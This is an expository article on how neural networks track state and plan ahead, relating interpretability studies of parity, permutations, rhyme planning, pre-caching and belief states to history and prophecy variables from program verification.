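The trained networks' errors fit this explanation. Half of the inputs in training were 1s, and accuracy fell on test sequences with a different proportion, especially when their number of 1s had been rare in training. The accuracy of an algorithm that updates one parity bit would not depend on the number of 1s. Recurrent networks stayed accurate, and so did transformers trained to write down each state. But errors are indirect evidence, and Liu and colleagues did not claim that the trained networks match their constructions.

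If the explanation is right, the intermediate parities do occur, because the network outputs all of them, but it computes each from its own count rather than from the previous parity. Stuttering can match the sequence of outputs but cannot make each parity depend on the one before it.

### Tracking rearrangements

Li and colleagues looked inside the networks for signs of particular algorithms. They generated a million sequences, each with 100 rearrangements of either three or five objects, and trained models to output the objects' order after every step. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a model already trained on ordinary text.

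To test which activations mattered, they changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, ran the model, restored the original activations for the first t positions at one layer, and checked whether the original answer returned. The number of early positions that no longer affect the answer grows by one with each layer in a sequential algorithm, but roughly doubles in an algorithm that combines neighbouring groups, like our three-layer network. Seven layers are then enough for 100 steps, because 2⁷ = 128.

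Li and colleagues found the doubling pattern in every model they describe in detail and no evidence of a sequential algorithm. The probe results were consistent with this, since deeper layers contained the correct order for exponentially longer sequences. They caution that a model using a given algorithm must show that algorithm's patterns, but other algorithms might produce the same patterns.

Some models used only this method, while others first computed the parity of every state. In a model of the second kind trained on three objects, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct order a probability of one third. Three of the six possible orders have each parity, so we would expect this result if the activations there encoded only the parity. Restoring activations in the middle layers produced answers with the wrong parity, so the model uses the parity to compute its answer.

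For models that only combine groups, a stuttering variable can supply the missing steps, and the states appear at their own positions. For models that compute parity first, a map that treated the early layers as stuttering steps would ignore the parities computed there, which change the answer. The sequential algorithm has no variable for the parity of a state it has not reached, so describing these models requires a different algorithm, not just added stuttering steps.

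Model type and earlier training affected the choice between the two methods more than model size did. GPT-2 models split about evenly. Pythia models pretrained on text tended to combine groups directly, while those without pretraining tended to compute parity first. Training a model beforehand to predict parity made it use the parity method, which generally worked less well on longer sequences. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) says it is an open question when training favours algebraic shortcuts over sequential or parallel composition.

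### When the states in between are missing

Both studies trained models to report every intermediate state. Tang and colleagues used models without such training and found no sign that these models update the boxes' contents step by step. They trained probes on the last token before the answer. For objects mentioned in the prompt, probes identified the correct box less than 30% of the time, where chance was about 12%. Probes that predicted only whether the object was in the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, where chance was 50%.

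The earlier contents of that box did not appear in earlier layers either. The model seems to collect the relevant operations all at once when it reaches the question. The cache still contains the operations, so a map could read them and work out the contents after each one, but then the map would be doing the tracking. Linear probes may have missed intermediate states encoded in another form, but this evidence gives no reason to include such states in a description of what the model stores.

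Models can also write the intermediate states as tokens. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers learned to combine sequences of group elements by writing the running result after each one. For the group of even rearrangements of five objects, they were always right on sequences of up to 128 elements. When the experimenters erased the written results, accuracy fell to chance, so the models were using the states they had stored.

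In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to write such states, then gradually removed the states from the training examples. Networks with only four layers could learn to do tasks of 15 to 25 steps without writing the states. For the same number of weights, wide networks succeeded more often than deep ones. We would expect the reverse if the network had moved each written state into its own layer. Removing the written states also tended to make the networks less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of input, much as Liu and colleagues found for shortcuts.

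Recurrent networks can keep the state without writing it out. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) describes one that tracks rearrangements of five objects in short programs. Rescaling the output of one component made the network's predictions of the state much worse, while rescaling the others did not, so the network depends on that component to track the state.

Current language models still fail at long tasks of this kind. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests models on sequences of up to 64,000 changes. Leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI do well when each change simply gives a variable a new value. Their accuracy falls as sequences get longer if the new value depends on the old one, as in x = x + 5, or if variables swap values, and it is close to zero on the hardest problems. An auxiliary variable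 can't help to match a model with the correct algorithm on problems the model gets wrong, because adding the variable doesn't change the model's answers.

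## What would a prophecy variable mean in a search of activations?

A map from activations to an algorithm needs a prophecy variable if the algorithm makes a choice earlier than the network does. This can happen while a language model writes text, because each new token is partly random, but not while a network processes a fixed input, which already determines the output. The rhyming example below, the test that follows it, and the link between beliefs and backward simulations are our own.

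### One pass or many

We have seen that there is always a forward simulation from a network to a deterministic algorithm that gives the same answers, so proving that the network implements the algorithm requires no prophecy variable. This remains true if the algorithm makes arbitrary choices after it receives the input. For example, if the algorithm picks a number in an early layer that must match the final answer, the map can compute the network's answer from the input and pick that number. At most, we need a history variable that records the input.

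To write text, a language model does one forward pass per token. Each pass gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and a separate program called the sampler draws one token at random. The token then becomes part of the input for the next pass. If we run the model twice on the same prompt, its activations are the same until the sampler draws different tokens.

Some experiments remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token. The prompt then determines the whole text, so a map can predict any later word by running the model up to that point, and a prophecy variable is again unnecessary. When tokens are drawn randomly, the draws usually come from a program whose internal state determines them, and we could let the map read that state. But the network never reads it, so the map would describe the sampler rather than the network.

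### Choosing the rhyme first

Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "light" and the second begins "What a". The line can end in three ways.

| Ending | Probability |
|---|---|
| lovely night | 1/4 |
| lovely sight | 1/2 |
| stormy night | 1/4 |

One procedure picks the rhyme word and then finds an adjective to go before it. Another writes the line word by word.

| Procedure | First choice | Second choice |
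|---|---|---|
| Rhyme first | night 1/2, sight 1/2 | for night: lovely 1/2, stormy 1/2; for sight: always lovely |
| Word by word | lovely 3/4, stormy 1/4 | after lovely: night 1/3, sight 2/3; after stormy: always night |

Each line has the same probability under both procedures. For example, "Lovely sight" has probability 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 under one and 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 under the other.

Now suppose that a network writes word by word and we propose the rhyme-first procedure as its algorithm. By the time the text reads "What a lovely", the algorithm has already chosen a rhyme word. A map that picks "night" as this word fails when the sampler draws "sight", and vice versa. The network is in the same state either way, so no function of its activations can give the right word. A record of the past does not help, because the past is also the same. A prophecy variable that guesses the rhyme word solves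 the problem, as it did for the automata with *b* and *c*. In the other direction, the map from the rhyme-first procedure to the word-by-word one ignores the chosen rhyme until it appears in the text.

The proof with a prophecy variable shows only that the rhyme-first procedure can produce every line that the network can. It doesn't show how often the procedure produces each line, because implementation, as Lamport and Merz define it, and trace inclusion both ignore probabilities. The proof would still work if the rhyme-first procedure picked "night" 99% of the time.

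Hasuo's backward simulations account for probabilities by replacing the guess with a set of weights, which here are the chances that the line will end with each word.

| Text so far | Weight on night | Weight on sight |
|---|---|---|
| What a | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| What a lovely | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| What a stormy | 1 | 0 |

For example, the network writes "lovely" with probability 3/4, after which "night" has weight 1/3, and the product is 1/4. In the rhyme-first procedure, "night" has weight 1/2 at the start and "lovely" then follows with probability 1/2, which also gives 1/4. The other cases agree.

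The network's state determines these weights but not the word itself. Activations can therefore contain the odds of each rhyme word, but not the result of a draw the sampler has not yet made.

### A test for stored choices

A language model could not carry out our rhyme-first procedure exactly as described. The procedure makes a random choice before it writes anything, but the model's activations at the end of the prompt are the same on every run. They might favour one word or encode odds for several, but they cannot contain "night" on half the runs and "sight" on the other half. After the sampler has drawn a few tokens, the activations can depend on them and may contain a definite choice.

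To find out whether the network has stored a choice of rhyme word, we can keep the text so far and sample the rest many times. If the word varies, the current state does not determine it, and mapping that state to an algorithm that has already chosen the word requires a prophecy variable. If the word stays the same, we can change the activations that seem to represent it so that they represent another word. If the later text changes to suit the new word, the network has stored the choice and we need no prophecy variable. If the intervention changes how often each word appears but does not determine which one appears, the activations contain a preference.

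The first line determines the rhyming sound, so an algorithm that stores the sound needs no prophecy variable for it. Only the choice among words with that sound is still undetermined.

### Planned rhymes

In 2025 Anthropic researchers looked for planned rhymes in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used an auxiliary model to break the activations into features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made "habit" much more common as the last word, as Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What's the plan?*. It also changed the words before it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

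The Anthropic researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. The model therefore stores something about the last word and uses it to write the rest of the line. But two candidates were active at once, so the newline seems to hold a weighted list instead of a single choice. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

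Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, did the same for lines with another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages to the activations of a single token. In most models, the second line then took the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without the change. In one example, Gemma 2 9B wrote "bathed in a golden light" in place of "where true joy will sing".

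They also tested whether the earlier words in the line had changed to suit the new rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in the final word again. The model produced the new rhyme about as often as it produced the original rhyme in unmodified lines, so the earlier words led towards the new rhyme.

All the models responded to a change at the last word of the first line, but only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly to a change at the newline. The position matters because a change at the last word may have the same effect as replacing that word in the input. The model could then use the replaced word when it produces the rhyme, without having planned anything.

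In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found a similar difference between models. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, a linear probe at the newline predicted the rhyme much better than a probe at the next token. They then replaced the activations at the newline with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the resulting lines took the other rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, which continued to use the last word of the first line even though a probe could find the rhyme at the newline.

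In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call something planning only if a representation of a future word causes the model to write both that word and a context that suits it. Predicting a later word from activations is not enough. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict its later tokens, but the model doesn't need to plan.

They found a short-range case that meets both conditions. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". Of the Qwen3 models they tested, only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Setting the features for the planned word to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" correctly. The prompt largely determines the answer here, so this is an early choice that the network stores.

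They found less planning in couplets. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes in the largest model. However, the words leading up to the rhyme suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. When they kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme, it was equally likely to produce that rhyme after the new words as after the original ones.

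This seems to conflict with the results of Maar and colleagues, who found that the earlier words changed to suit the rhyme, but the tests differ. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the intervention before asking for the last word, so only the words in between could produce the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept both, so the intervention may have hidden a smaller effect of the words. Hanna and Ameisen's features also captured only some of the activations related to rhyme.

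Most of these experiments on open models changed the rhyming sound, which the first line determines. They show that the models store the sound and sometimes move it to a new position, but not that the models select a particular word early. The experiments on "rabbit" and "habit" are better evidence of early selection.

### Preparing for later tokens

A network can prepare for later tokens without choosing them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two explanations for why activations help to predict later tokens. In "pre-caching", the network computes something now only because it will be useful later. In "breadcrumbs", whatever helps to predict the next token also happens to help with later ones.

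To separate them, Wu and colleagues used "myopic" training, in which errors on later tokens do not affect how the network learns to process earlier ones. This training does not reward pre-caching. They first tried a task where pre-caching should help. At each position n, the network reads a random number xₙ. It must usually return xₙ, but sometimes the sum of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps to compute each one when its number arrives.

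Two-layer transformers learned to do this with ordinary training but not with myopic training. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the scaled error was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

The difference was much smaller on natural text. GPT-2's average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens scored 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier tokens therefore came from breadcrumbs. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

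*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. In Gemma 2, features that came from pre-caching contributed less to predicting later tokens than features that directly helped predict the next one. How far ahead a network prepares also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), activations carried information mainly about the next few tokens when the network generated strings from a grammar, but about more distant tokens when it had to find a path.

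Neither explanation requires a prophecy variable. The value sin(10xₙ) depends only on a number the network has already read, and the network can store that value whether or not it uses it later.

### Decisions that depend on sampling

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so more random draws can affect the decision. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, gave four such models prompts with two possible outcomes, such as complying with a request or refusing it, and sampled ten responses to each prompt. Between 23% and 88% of prompts led to both outcomes, depending on the model and the type of decision.

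They then cut responses off after each sentence and sampled ten new endings from that point. Small differences in wording could affect the outcome. In one example, the model complied 70% of the time after a first sentence that began "Okay, so I need to", but 40% of the time after one that began "Alright, so I need to". A linear probe on the activations at the end of each sentence predicted the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy. Its probability estimates were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points for free-form answers and 20 to 30 for multiple-choice questions.

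If two endings that start from the same state lead to different outcomes, no probe on that state can predict both correctly. For these prompts, an algorithm that decides first and then writes a justification would need a prophecy variable, but one that keeps a probability and updates it after each sentence would not.

When all ten responses to a prompt agree, the model may have decided before it starts to reason. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports such early decisions about whether to call an external tool. A probe could predict the decision with more than 90% accuracy before the models had written any reasoning. Changing the activations at that point reversed some of the decisions, so the activations contained information that the models later used.

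*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) predicts a model's later activations from those before the first token of its answer. Because the later activations depend on which tokens the sampler draws, it predicts a probability distribution over them as well as their average.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

The same distinction between a fact and its probability arises when a network learns to predict a random process. In a hidden Markov process, a system moves at random between hidden states and produces a token with each move, but an observer sees only the tokens.

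*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of a process with three hidden states, S₀, S₁ and Sᵣ. The process produces 0 from S₀, then 1 from S₁, then a random bit from Sᵣ, and repeats. Suppose an observer starts with no idea where the process is in this cycle. The observer's belief is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

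| Tokens so far | S₀ | S₁ | Sᵣ | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After the tokens 1, 0, the process may be in S₀ or S₁, so no function of the past can determine the actual state. The next token will reveal which it was, so a prophecy variable that predicts this token would let a map determine the current state. The belief over states is a function of the past, so it needs no prophecy variable.

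To update a belief, write it as a row η of probabilities. Let the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contain, in row i and column j, the probability that the process produces x and moves to state j when it starts in state i. After the token x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x.

This formula gives a backward simulation in Hasuo's sense. Suppose that a network generates tokens with exactly the right probabilities, and use the belief as the weights on the hidden states. The network produces x with probability ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**, and hidden state v then has weight η′(v). The product is the v-th entry of ηT⁽ˣ⁾. If we instead pick a hidden state using the old belief η and let the process take a step, the probability that it produces x and moves to v is the same entry. The two sides of Hasuo's inequality are therefore equal. (His theory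 covers only runs that end, so we must give both systems the same small chance of stopping after each token.)

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on tokens from such processes and looked for the beliefs in the transformers' activations. For one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs formed a fractal. A linear map from the 64 activations of the final layer reproduced this fractal closely.

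In another process, every third bit depended on the two random bits before it. This process has 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next token, so a network that stored only the prediction would lose the differences between those beliefs. Distances between beliefs in the activations closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but only weakly matched the distances between the predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers could recover these beliefs only by combining all the layers, so a search of any single layer would have missed them.

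In a later experiment, *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combined five independent hidden processes into one stream of tokens. A joint belief about all five could vary in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10. The trained network's activations varied mostly in about 10 dimensions, which suggests that the network represented the beliefs separately.

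In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary-looking text while an added signal pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The direction had a 5% chance of changing at each token. An ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made could identify the current direction only 76.2% of the time. No function of the past text can do better on average, so neither can any map from the activations of a network that reads the text. A linear map from the activations of a smaller transformer trained on the text identified the direction 57.7% of the time and explained about half of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs (R² = 0.49).

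These results show that beliefs are present in activations, but not that the networks use them to make predictions. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether their transformers carry out the belief update. A network can predict well from recent tokens alone. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found that a small transformer trained on a three-state process did almost exactly this, with predictions that closely matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens.

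Dai and colleagues also tested 12 pretrained language models on 75 hidden Markov processes, and no single known method matched the models' predictions in every case. They found that some of the models' early layers contained information that later layers did not use.
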